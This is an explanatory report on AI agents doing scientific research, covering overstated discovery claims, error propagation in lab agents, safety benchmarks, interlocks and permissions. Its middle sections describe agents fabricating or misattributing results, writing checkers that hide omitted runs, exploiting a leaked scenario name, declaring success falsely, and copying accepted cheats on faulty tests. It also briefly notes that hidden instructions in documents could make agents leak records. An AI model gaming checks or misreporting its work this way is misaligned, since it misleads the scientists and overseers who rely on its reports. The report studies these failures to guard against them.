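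The other finding is about neurons in a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early. In older mice, these neurons' flippase genes, which help cells keep an "eat me" signal off their surface, were less active. In nearby immune cells, genes for swallowing other cells were more active. Kosmos concluded that ageing exposes the signal and the immune cells remove the neurons. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in an independent mouse dataset and a similar one in human tissue, so the association is probably real. But ageing could change both sets of genes separately. The researchers report no experiment that restored the flippases and counted the surviving neurons.

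### Successes without a denominator

In August 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reported that two Claude models had designed small proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets. This result is easier to judge than most because the laboratory measured the property the proteins were designed to have, and the company disclosed the one failure. However, attaching to a protein is only an early step towards a drug.

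Anthropic's next announcement drew more criticism. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes how 950 Claude agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours and found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists objected that earlier work existed and that the company was exaggerating. One wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly publicly agreed. A pattern in sequences is an association, and it takes experiments to learn what the enzyme does.

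The Chalmers laboratory completes more of the research cycle than any of these systems, since it can choose a question, get an experimental result and revise its ideas. Ross King, the study's senior author, expects such laboratories to investigate biology much faster than people can. Wik's announcement reports no effect sizes or control groups, so it supports the claim that the laboratory ran the cycle, but not any particular discovery about yeast.

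*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that even a fully closed loop checks only whether a result occurred. An agent can follow a correct protocol, get a real measurement and attach an unsupported explanation to it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against the related mistake of treating a hypothesis that is ready to test as a discovery. Both criticisms apply more to Robin's ABCA1 result and to KIRA6 than to the protein designs, whose developers claimed little more than the laboratory had measured.

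Selection makes the record look better than it is. Mitchener and colleagues say that early runs for three of their seven findings gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data. Ghareeb and colleagues cite Robin's hypotheses for ten more diseases as evidence of its breadth, but a hypothesis counts as a success only after it passes a test it could have failed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings, but call the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "often anecdotal".

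A fairer test would not be hard to design. Co-Scientist chose from a list of 2,300 approved drugs. A laboratory could test equal numbers of drugs picked from that list by Co-Scientist, by oncologists working without it, and at random, without telling the experimenters how each drug was chosen. It would then report every result, including those for drugs that had no effect.

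## False reports and shortcuts in research done by agents

Most people who read an agent's paper never open the code or the logs. Suppose the paper reports that a fertiliser raised crop yields by 10%, after adjusting for soil quality. The table shows five ways that sentence could mislead them.

| Failure | What the agent did | What a reader wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented result | It never ran the analysis | There is evidence of an effect |
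| Misattributed number | The 10% is real but belongs to another fertiliser | The evidence is about this fertiliser |
| Method that differs from the code | Its code left out soil quality | Better soil can't explain the higher yields |
| Selective reporting | It ran twenty analyses and reported the largest effect | Chance is an unlikely explanation |
| Shortcut | It found the expected answer in a file | The data led to the answer |

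The agent may have done any of these on purpose or by carelessness, and the paper looks the same either way.

### 135 papers and an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out research that a scientist has proposed. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, suggested 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents attempted all 15. Each got the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and could do all the experiments on a computer.

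The scientists' conditions became a rubric of specific questions about each paper, grouped into three gates. The integrity gate covers, for example, whether the numbers match the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. The completeness gate covers required files, and the sufficiency gate covers the scientist's own standard for a successful study. To pass a gate, a paper must pass every item in it. The agents knew these conditions in advance. GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, and an item passed if at least three of the four gradings passed it.

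Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity gate, one passed the completeness gate and none passed the sufficiency gate.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers through the integrity gate (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 |
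| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the best agents look worse than they are. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the judge's verdicts on about 18 integrity items per paper. An agent that passed each item 90% of the time would pass all 18 in only 15% of its papers (0.9¹⁸). If a paper had needed to pass only 90% of the items, the top three agents would have had 13, 9 and 9 papers pass. The other six would still have had none, so the strict rule doesn't explain their failures.

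Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing papers as "not honest", a label that covers a wide range of faults. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. Only two contained hard-coded results, which are numbers that the agent typed in and presented as computed. Some mismatches are small, such as a claim of ten repeated runs where the logs show nine. Others undermine the conclusion. One paper reported that the agent had trained its models on an identical schedule in every condition, but the records show different schedules, which could explain the difference that the paper attributed to something else.

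Poor self-checking let many errors through. In 58 of the 64 attempts whose records the researchers read, the agent accepted its own checks too readily. In one of the 58, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the same program, so the checker missed the omission and reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent continued to rely on the checker.

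### Real numbers in the wrong place

When an agent reports a wrong number, it may have invented the number or attached a real result to the wrong claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files and found support for 158. Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 matched a real value that belonged to something else, and 6 had no source in the files. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

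One paper reported an accuracy score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the matching value in its files was a time of 1.57 seconds. Mixing up the method and the baseline is especially harmful to a causal claim, which depends on the difference between them.

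These results don't show that fabrication is rare, because the study traced only numbers, and an agent can falsely say that it ran a control experiment without giving any number.

Searching the files for each reported number doesn't solve the problem, because a large set of files contains almost any number. In the study, such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported results. The researchers' own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label on the matching value in the files:

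score = shared words / (√(different words in total) × √(words in the paper's passage))

Suppose the passage has 8 distinctive words, the label has 5, and they share 3. There are 10 different words in total, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √8) ≈ 0.34, well above the threshold of 0.12. The checker repeats this for ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all ten.

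The check certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were correct. But 80 of the 126 results it didn't certify were also correct, so failing the check doesn't prove that a number is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human checkers, recognised 95% of the correct results but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work best together. In a test on 129 of the results, both approved 52, and 51 of those were correct.

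The number of papers that pass also depends on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers with the same rubric, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, passed 6. GPT-6 Astra was also grading its own model's papers, so its ranking needs independent support, and two results provide some. Claude Opus 5.5 also rated OpenAI's agents highest as a group, and the checker, which uses no language model, certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but no more than 17% for any other agent. However, the checker could process only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers. It certified just 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, despite that agent's high integrity score. This mismatch may arise because the rubric has only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so the judge may have checked little beyond the headline results.

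### Searching until something is significant

A paper's conclusion can be wrong because of what the agent left out, even if every number is correct and correctly labelled. An analyst comparing a treated and an untreated group can choose among several outcomes, time periods, subgroups and sets of controls. Four outcomes and five time periods make twenty analyses. If the treatment does nothing, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers this figure, but it can stay far above the 5% that a reader would assume. Choosing controls to get a particular answer can do more damage, because a larger sample doesn't remove the bias this creates. In the hospital example, an agent that wanted to show harm could do so just by leaving severity out of the controls.

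People do ask agents for such searches. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), about an agent that helps staff analyse product experiments, quotes a real request: "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Such requests occasionally succeeded. Analysts' limited time used to restrict these searches, and an agent removes that limit.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested what agents do when explicitly told to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. Someone checking only the estimates would have missed the bias, because they barely moved while Claude Code's verdicts on the hypothesis changed. In 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 normally, OpenAI's Codex counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two tests was significant.

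Pressure to confirm a result does the most harm when an agent lacks what it needs to reproduce that result. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), some tasks lacked the necessary data or code, and the correct response was to say so. When the prompt encouraged agents to recover the published findings, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Their accuracy over all tasks didn't fall, so the problem was visible only when these tasks were scored separately.

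The evidence is more mixed when nobody asks for a particular result. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four agents simulated financial data. When the data contained no real predictor of returns, all four produced false positives more often than a standard test did. Telling the agents to use a 5% significance level reduced false positives among the three commercial agents, but they also found fewer real predictors. The instruction seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at telling a real predictor from chance.

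*Inference after coding agents* (2026) found no significant evidence that Claude favoured significant results, even after the researchers disguised where the data came from. They warn that this doesn't establish that Claude resists such selection, and the selection varied with the model and context. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. That offers little protection, because an agent can search for a significant result using only sound analyses.

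*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the strongest counterexample. Its researchers read all the code and model calls behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people had predicted that they would pick results selectively. Two papers are too few to show how often agents report honestly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that agents in another 2026 study, InnovationEval, ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and said little or nothing about doing so.

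### Shortcuts, and how they spread

In CausalGame, the drone-design game, some agents found an unintended shortcut. Chen and colleagues noticed that these agents knew a suspicious amount about the hidden scenario. The game's software was returning the scenario's internal name. One agent saw a name that included "trap" and "env_shift" and worked out, without running an experiment, that conditions would change before the final test.

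In the 13 affected models, the agent repeated the scenario's name in its report in 20 to 62% of trials. Survival in those trials was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than after the researchers hid the name. For GLM-5.1, survival was 94% in those trials and 66% after the name was hidden. The best possible designs achieve only 78 to 85%, so some agents may have exploited more than the name. Anyone who saw only the survival rates would have credited these agents with good causal reasoning.

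The researchers also found 39 sessions in which an agent declared success with a design that fell far short of the target. GLM-4.7 reported that its mission was complete before it received the result, which was 50.1% survival against a target of 75%. These sessions are a small share of the roughly 2,500 the study planned, and either overconfidence or deceit could explain them. Even so, they show that a laboratory shouldn't let an agent decide for itself whether it has succeeded.

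Agents can copy each other's shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code that produced the test's expected output. Among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

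In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

Vaid also placed a persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison may overstate the influence of neighbours, because neighbouring agents could cheat for a shared reason. Experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label provide stronger causal evidence. Agents copied the cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted".

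Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the spread of cheating depends on the model. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how fast a flawed analysis would spread through a shared archive of research.

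### 936 agents that checked one another

Sharing work can also help agents correct mistakes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. People chose the topics and provided the hardware, but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers.

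In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Equal credit reduces the incentive to search for a positive result, but the study, as Maier describes it, doesn't separate the effect of this rule from other differences between this community and ordinary research.

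The agents also founded a journal. When its panel of referees stopped working for a while, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that the benchmark answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

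Referees who read only the text did much worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections were weak evidence that a paper still had the flaw. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of these, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the paper's main conclusion.

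Agents can misinterpret results even when their numbers are accurate and their code works. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that there was no effect. An estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 4, for example, has a 95% interval from about −3 to 13, so it isn't significant, but a large effect is still possible.

### What plans, reruns and records can catch

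Preregistration, recording the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data, is the usual protection against selective reporting. This doesn't work if the agent already has the data, because it can try twenty analyses in minutes and then write a plan for the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a similar problem in studies that use a language model in the analysis, since researchers can rerun a released model until it gives the result they want. It proposes committing to an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. For other studies, someone could withhold the outcome data until the agent has submitted its plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists what a plan should fix when agents are the experiment's subjects, including the model version, the tools and the rules for excluding runs.

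Rerunning the code can expose hard-coded answers and numbers that the code doesn't produce. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a model from a different family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. All five final runs produced papers whose results could be recomputed. But if an agent runs many analyses and reports only one, rerunning that one will give the same answer and won't reveal the others. A reviewer also needs a log of every analysis, which the agent can't edit.

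Evidence-to-claim records go further by linking each statement to its support. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, which records the source behind an idea, the code that implemented it and the experiment behind each conclusion. In a traffic-forecasting project, the plan was to add corrections to an existing model, but the first version replaced the model. A paper that credited the result to the corrections would have described an experiment that was never run. Later versions restored the original model.

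The researchers checked claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems in three projects. The table adds up their published counts.

| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatch | 3 | 14 |
| Not verifiable at first | 26 | 172 |
| Of these, supported after a wider search | 22 | 113 |
| Of these, mismatched after a wider search | 1 | 34 |

The records mainly help people check claims without a long search. The combined rate of mismatched and unverifiable claims was 4 to 17% for XCIENTIST, depending on the project and the type of claim, and 10 to 100% for the other systems. Most of that gap came from claims that nobody could verify at first, and most of those turned out to be correct after the wider search. XCIENTIST also had fewer mismatches after that search, 4 compared with 48. These counts are rough because XCIENTIST's developers did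 the comparison, each system made different claims, and human reviewers changed 6 of the 20 labels they checked.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested a similar kind of record by deliberately inflating some of a study's claims. AI auditors with access to the records identified the inflated claims with an F1 score of 0.965. Claims that an agent gets wrong on its own may be harder to spot.

A complete record can show where a number came from without showing that the comparison was the right one. Suppose an agent preregisters the crude comparison from the hospital example, runs exactly that analysis, and links the result of minus 10 points to the correct file. The report would pass all of these checks even though the treatment works.

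## Errors that become actions in the laboratory

An agent that controls databases, orders or robots can act on its own mistake at once, whereas a false sentence in a paper does no harm until somebody acts on it. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, BioPharma Dive, September 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, meaning one that affects the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. The agent got something small wrong and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned that when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision, it can change which tools the agent uses and what evidence it looks at.

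If an agent wrongly decides that a molecule is safe for the liver, later tests on cells or animals may reveal the error. But if it wrongly decides that the molecule is harmful, it drops the molecule, and nobody runs the test that would have shown it was safe.

### One false cause, four wrong decisions

Suppose a laboratory's records show that a reaction gives less product at 40°C than at 60°C. The runs at 40°C used an old bottle of solvent that had absorbed water. The water spoils the reaction, nobody recorded it, and temperature makes no difference. An agent reads the records and concludes that the reaction needs heat. It then makes four decisions:

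- **Dose:** it heats the next batch to 70°C.
- **Reagent:** it orders a solvent with a higher boiling point.
- **Candidate drugs:** it drops three molecules that would break down at 70°C.
- **Next experiment:** it compares 65, 70 and 75°C, all with the new solvent.

The new bottle is dry, so the yield improves, and the agent counts this as support for its theory. The next experiment can't correct this error because it doesn't vary the water.

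Real agents also turn doubtful evidence into definite answers. *Crucible* (2026) tested 14 models on chemistry research tasks with working software. In one task, a tool reported that a proposed molecule had the wrong formula. An agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still ranked that molecule first, as the "most plausible real compound", and ranked the candidate with the correct formula second. A chemist who ordered the top candidate would have received the wrong substance.

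In another task, the software rejected four of the eight calculations that DeepSeek V4 Pro planned. The agent noted that the remaining four were not enough, filled the gap by scaling a correction from a different shape of the molecule, and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. At room temperature, an error of that size would change a predicted ratio between two forms of a molecule by a factor of about 45. In seven tasks, no molecule could satisfy the constraints, but agents still submitted one in 90 of 98 attempts.

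Agents are better at choosing a tool than at giving it the right molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026) compared a specialised drug discovery agent with general programming agents. OpenAI's Codex chose the wrong tool 60 times, but in 494 actions it had the right sequence of tools and a wrong molecule or pair of molecules. The figures were 60 and 398 for Claude Code, and 14 and 111 for the specialised agent. The tool then does exactly what the call specifies. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats this step as a separate risk because one wrong parameter can turn a sensible intention into a harmful action.

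### Errors that stop the work and errors that don't

An error message is often a good outcome, because the agent can try again. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) recorded the steps of seven models in 558 runs on 124 scientific tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.5 explicit errors per run and GPT-5.4 made 0.08, yet a language model judged similar shares of their attempts successful (84% for Claude and 89% for GPT-5.4). Two thirds of Claude's errors were misuse of tools, such as sending a gene's name to a database of chemicals, which rejects the request.

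Silent errors are more dangerous. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions empty results, truncated files and outdated cached copies that an agent mistakes for successes. Checks on the format of a tool call don't detect these errors.

A chemistry agent may handle a molecule as a line of text, a graph of atoms and a three-dimensional shape. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Molecular LLM Agents* that each conversion between these forms can lose information and leave the agent working on a different molecule. For example, the common cough medicine dextromethorphan is the mirror image of levomethorphan, a strong opioid. If a conversion drops the marks that distinguish mirror images, the two have the same text. Some text formats guarantee that every string describes a valid molecule. This prevents crashes, but it also means that a mistake can produce another valid molecule instead of an error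 message.

An agent that makes errors may not get stuck, so a laboratory can't rely on stalled progress to detect them. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) altered the evidence that agents received during long tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.7 percentage points, but the agents' progress through the steps fell by only 1.2 points. When the alterations were to data and statistics, each of the eight models lost 34 to 53 points of accuracy and less than 4 points of progress.

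*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) separates missing results, which are usually obvious, from results that contradict other evidence. An agent should request a missing result again but check a contradictory one against an independent source. Some contradictory results instead pushed agents towards making a change, which in a laboratory could mean adding more of a reagent when they should have repeated the measurement.

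### Twenty steps at 95%

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all twenty steps of a project right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Errors often have a common source, though. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the agent starts with the wrong molecule, which ruins every step, and each of the twenty steps has a separate 2% chance of going wrong. Each step is still right about 95% of the time (0.97 × 0.98), but the project succeeds about 65% of the time (0.97 × 0.98²⁰). More projects succeed than if all errors were independent, but those that start with the wrong molecule are harder to recognise, because the results of all twenty steps can be consistent with one another.

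If errors are independent, a check that catches and corrects 80% of them as they happen lowers each step's error rate from 5% to 1%, and the project succeeds 82% of the time. In the example with the wrong molecule, if the check uses the same wrong molecule, it can correct only the separate errors. The success rate is then 90%, and the mistake at the start accounts for 3 of the 10 percentage points of failure. Asking more agents may not help with that mistake. Li and colleagues point out that a debate between agents is useful only if they bring different evidence, tools or aims, and can otherwise amplify an error they share.

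Early checks work better than late ones. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) planted a wrong item, such as the wrong record, early in a task and measured how often later steps used it. Locking the agent onto the item made the error spread up to 8.5 times as much. A second model call that rechecked the item took little compute and cut the spread by 79%.

By contrast, *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that a check at the end of a chain of agents reduced the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%. In one example, an agent gave a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the next agent calculated an increase of 8.3% from that figure. Each agent saw only the text from the one before it, so the final checker had nothing to compare the claim with. A laboratory should therefore check a molecule's identity against the original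 request before every expensive or irreversible step, not just when the report is finished.

### When to act and when to run another test

An agent that is probably right should still sometimes wait. Suppose a correct action gains 10, a wrong one costs 100, and doing nothing gains and costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if

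p > 100 / (100 + 10) ≈ 0.91

At 80% confidence, acting loses 12 on average, although the agent is right four times out of five.

The agent could also run a test first. In the next table, we assume the test is right 90% of the time, whether the agent's belief is true or false.

| Confidence before the test | Average result of acting at once | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −67 | 0 |
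| 80% | −12 | 5.2 |
| 95% | +4.5 | 3.6 |
| 99% | +8.9 | 0 |

In 100 cases where an agent holds a belief with 80% confidence, the belief is true in 80 and false in 20. The test approves 72 of the true beliefs and 2 of the false ones. Acting on the approved beliefs gains 720 and loses 200, a net gain of 5.2 for each of the 100 cases. An agent that never acts gains nothing, so the test is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 5.2 per case.

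The test is worth nothing at 30% or 99% because it can't change the decision. A favourable result would raise 30% only to 79%, which is too low to act on, and an unfavourable one would lower 99% only to 92%, which is still high enough.

The calculation depends on calibrated probabilities. An agent that claims 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will act and lose 12 on average. Such overconfidence seems to be common, since the agents' intervals in CausalDS contained the true value far less often than the agents claimed. The test's errors must also be unrelated to the agent's. Repeating the comparison of cold runs in wet solvent with hot runs in dry solvent would support the heat theory every time, so it could not reveal a mistake caused by the difference in solvent.

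If a mistake could cause an explosion, the loss might be 100,000 instead of 100, and the threshold rises to 99.99%. Showing that an agent is that reliable would take about 30,000 trials without an error. No laboratory will run that many, so laboratories need safeguards that don't depend on the agent's confidence.

### Physical hazards and how well models see them

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for making such laboratories safe, points out that ordinary laboratory safety assumes a trained person is present. A chemist notices when a reaction is heating out of control and intervenes, whereas software has to get the same warning from sensors.

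A laboratory robot may mix materials that react violently or release a toxic gas. It may misread the scene, for instance by missing a clear glass beaker or a warning label that faces away from the camera. A command may raise the pressure or temperature beyond what a vessel can withstand. A movement that was safe a second earlier may become dangerous when a technician reaches into the robot's workspace to pick up a fallen tube.

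*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise hazards from a robot's point of view. Cameras on the robot's head, torso and wrists recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The tasks range from a single movement to long procedures, and from harmless to so dangerous that the robot must refuse. The first test has 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In the second, models listed the hazards, explained the risk and wrote a plan in their own words. The table shows results, in percent, for six of the 32 models tested and a human comparison.

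| | Multiple choice | Overall safety score | Danger level correct, riskier tasks | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 92 | 87 | 95 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 54 | 67 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 53 | 77 | 42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73 | 51 | 72 | 42 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 75 | 49 | 64 | 49 |
| o3 | 79 | 49 | 54 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 42 | 70 | 33 |

Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to the other results. Of these six models, o3 did best on multiple choice and worst at judging how dangerous the riskier tasks were. When the models misjudged those tasks, they usually underestimated the danger.

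GPT-5.2's safety score of 54% is an average of ten measures, some of which penalise false alarms, so it doesn't mean that the model would act safely 54% of the time. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors in the answer key, but only 42% of the factors it named were in the key. For people, the figures were 85% and 90%. The scoring can't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-5.2's score fell by 23 points from multiple choice to the written test, while people's scores fell by only 5. All six models are now several releases old.

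LabSafety Bench is an earlier and larger test, with 3,128 items. It presents written laboratory scenarios and a smaller number of images, and it doesn't test whether a model refuses an unsafe instruction. *Safe-SDL* cites it as evidence that current models make serious safety mistakes. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, object that its images don't look much like real laboratories and mainly test whether a model recognises signs. The questions also indicate where the model should look, a cue it wouldn't have in a real accident.

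Staging real hazards would be dangerous, so they used 362 of its scenarios to generate 1,207 artificial images. Seven models were much better at finding hazards from a written list of the objects and their positions than from the image alone. In an extreme case, the small model LLaVA-NeXT 7B got an F1 score of 0 from images, 0.54 from text, and 0.72 when the text also noted which objects were flammable or breakable. So a model can apply a safety rule to a written description and still miss the same hazard in an image. Training two other models to describe the scene before judging it nearly doubled their scores on the artificial images and roughly tripled them on a small set of real ones.

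In all of these tests, a model responds to a scene or a description, and no robot carries out the plan. The scores therefore don't measure whether an agent would notice a leak halfway through a procedure, stop in time when a person walks in, or cope when a gripper drops a flask. Simulated laboratories can test some of this, but only for the accidents their designers thought to include.

### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgment

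Engineers can make many dangerous actions impossible whatever the agent believes. The first step is to write the operating limits in a form that software can check. *Safe-SDL* describes the state of the laboratory as a list of numbers x, such as temperatures, pressures and robot positions, and writes each limit as a function that must not exceed zero:

c(x) ≤ 0

For a vessel with a limit of 80°C, c(x) = T − 80. Other functions can represent incompatible chemicals, areas a robot must not enter, or the required order of steps.

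When the agent submits a request, the system reserves the equipment, records its current state, simulates the action and tests the result against the limits. The hardware moves only if the action passes, and sensors then confirm the outcome. If any stage fails, the system aborts, logs the failure and tries to return to the earlier state. The idea comes from databases, where a program can cancel a half-finished transaction. In a laboratory, the checks before execution matter most because software can't unmix two chemicals.

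Conditions can change while a command is running, so *Safe-SDL* also corrects commands in real time. Let h be the distance from the limit, here h = 80 − T. The controller requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast that distance changes and γ is a constant that engineers choose. For the vessel, this means the temperature may rise by at most γ(80 − T) degrees a minute. With γ = 0.1, the most it allows is 2 degrees a minute at 60°C, 0.5 at 75°C and none at 80°C. If the agent requests 3 degrees a minute at 60°C, the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule and heats at 2.

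The guarantee holds only if the controller's model of the equipment is right and the equipment is powerful enough to carry out its commands. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, the controller has no safe command left. The rule also fails if a faulty thermometer reads 60°C when the vessel is at 85°C.

Hardware interlocks work even when the software fails. A door switch can cut power to the robot arm when somebody opens the door, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the computer's command. An emergency stop lets a person halt the equipment, but engineers have to decide what "stop" means for each machine. Cutting power is usually safe for a robot arm, but cutting it to a cooling pump during a hot reaction could cause an accident.

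### A safe experiment on the wrong cause

The agent that attributed the low yield to cold could pass all of these checks. Its planned temperature of 70°C is below the limit, its chemicals are compatible, and nobody is near the robot. Simulation may also support the plan, because a model fitted to the laboratory's records would predict a better yield at a higher temperature. A person approving the run would see nothing alarming.

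The safeguards measure how close the equipment is to a dangerous state, which doesn't depend on whether the agent's theory is true. They can prevent an explosion because engineers know in advance what conditions cause one, but engineers can't know beforehand what causes a low yield, because the experiment is meant to find that out.

The harm from such an error is also easy to miss, because it may not involve an accident. A robot could safely run a hundred batches at the wrong temperature, and the results would enter the records that the next agent reads. If the false belief concerns a disease, as with the cell whose stress came from gene A and not gene B, a laboratory could spend years on a drug for the wrong target.

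To catch this kind of error, the agent would have to run an experiment that distinguishes between the possible causes before acting on its theory. A batch at 40°C with fresh solvent will still give a poor yield if cold is the problem, but a normal yield if water is. That single batch costs less than the new solvent and would also have saved the three drug candidates.

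## Permissions, dangerous requests and responsibility

The agent that blamed the cold could order a new solvent and heat a batch to 70°C only because somebody had given it a purchasing account and control of the reactor. Interlocks limit what the equipment can do regardless of who controls it, while permissions determine what the agent can access, including the laboratory's files, data and money.

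### Reading, proposing and executing

An agent with access to a resource may be able to read it, propose changes for a person to accept or reject, or make changes itself.

| Resource | Reading | Proposing | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | Opens the raw data | Suggests a correction | Overwrites the data |
| Patient records | Looks up diagnoses | Suggests patients for a trial | Changes a treatment order |
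| Purchasing | Sees prices and stock | Fills in an order | Spends the money |
| Instruments | Sees sensor readings | Writes a protocol | Runs it |

A person can stop a wrong proposal, such as the one to withdraw the treatment in the hospital example, before it does harm. So it makes sense to let an agent propose much more than it may execute, and to let it execute mainly what the laboratory can undo, such as edits to a copy of the data.

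An agent's access to read data needs limits too, because a laboratory can't undo the leak of a patient's diagnosis the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup. An agent that can both read patient records and send data to the internet could leak the records by mistake, or because a document it read contained hidden instructions. Removing names from the records and never giving one agent both kinds of access would help.

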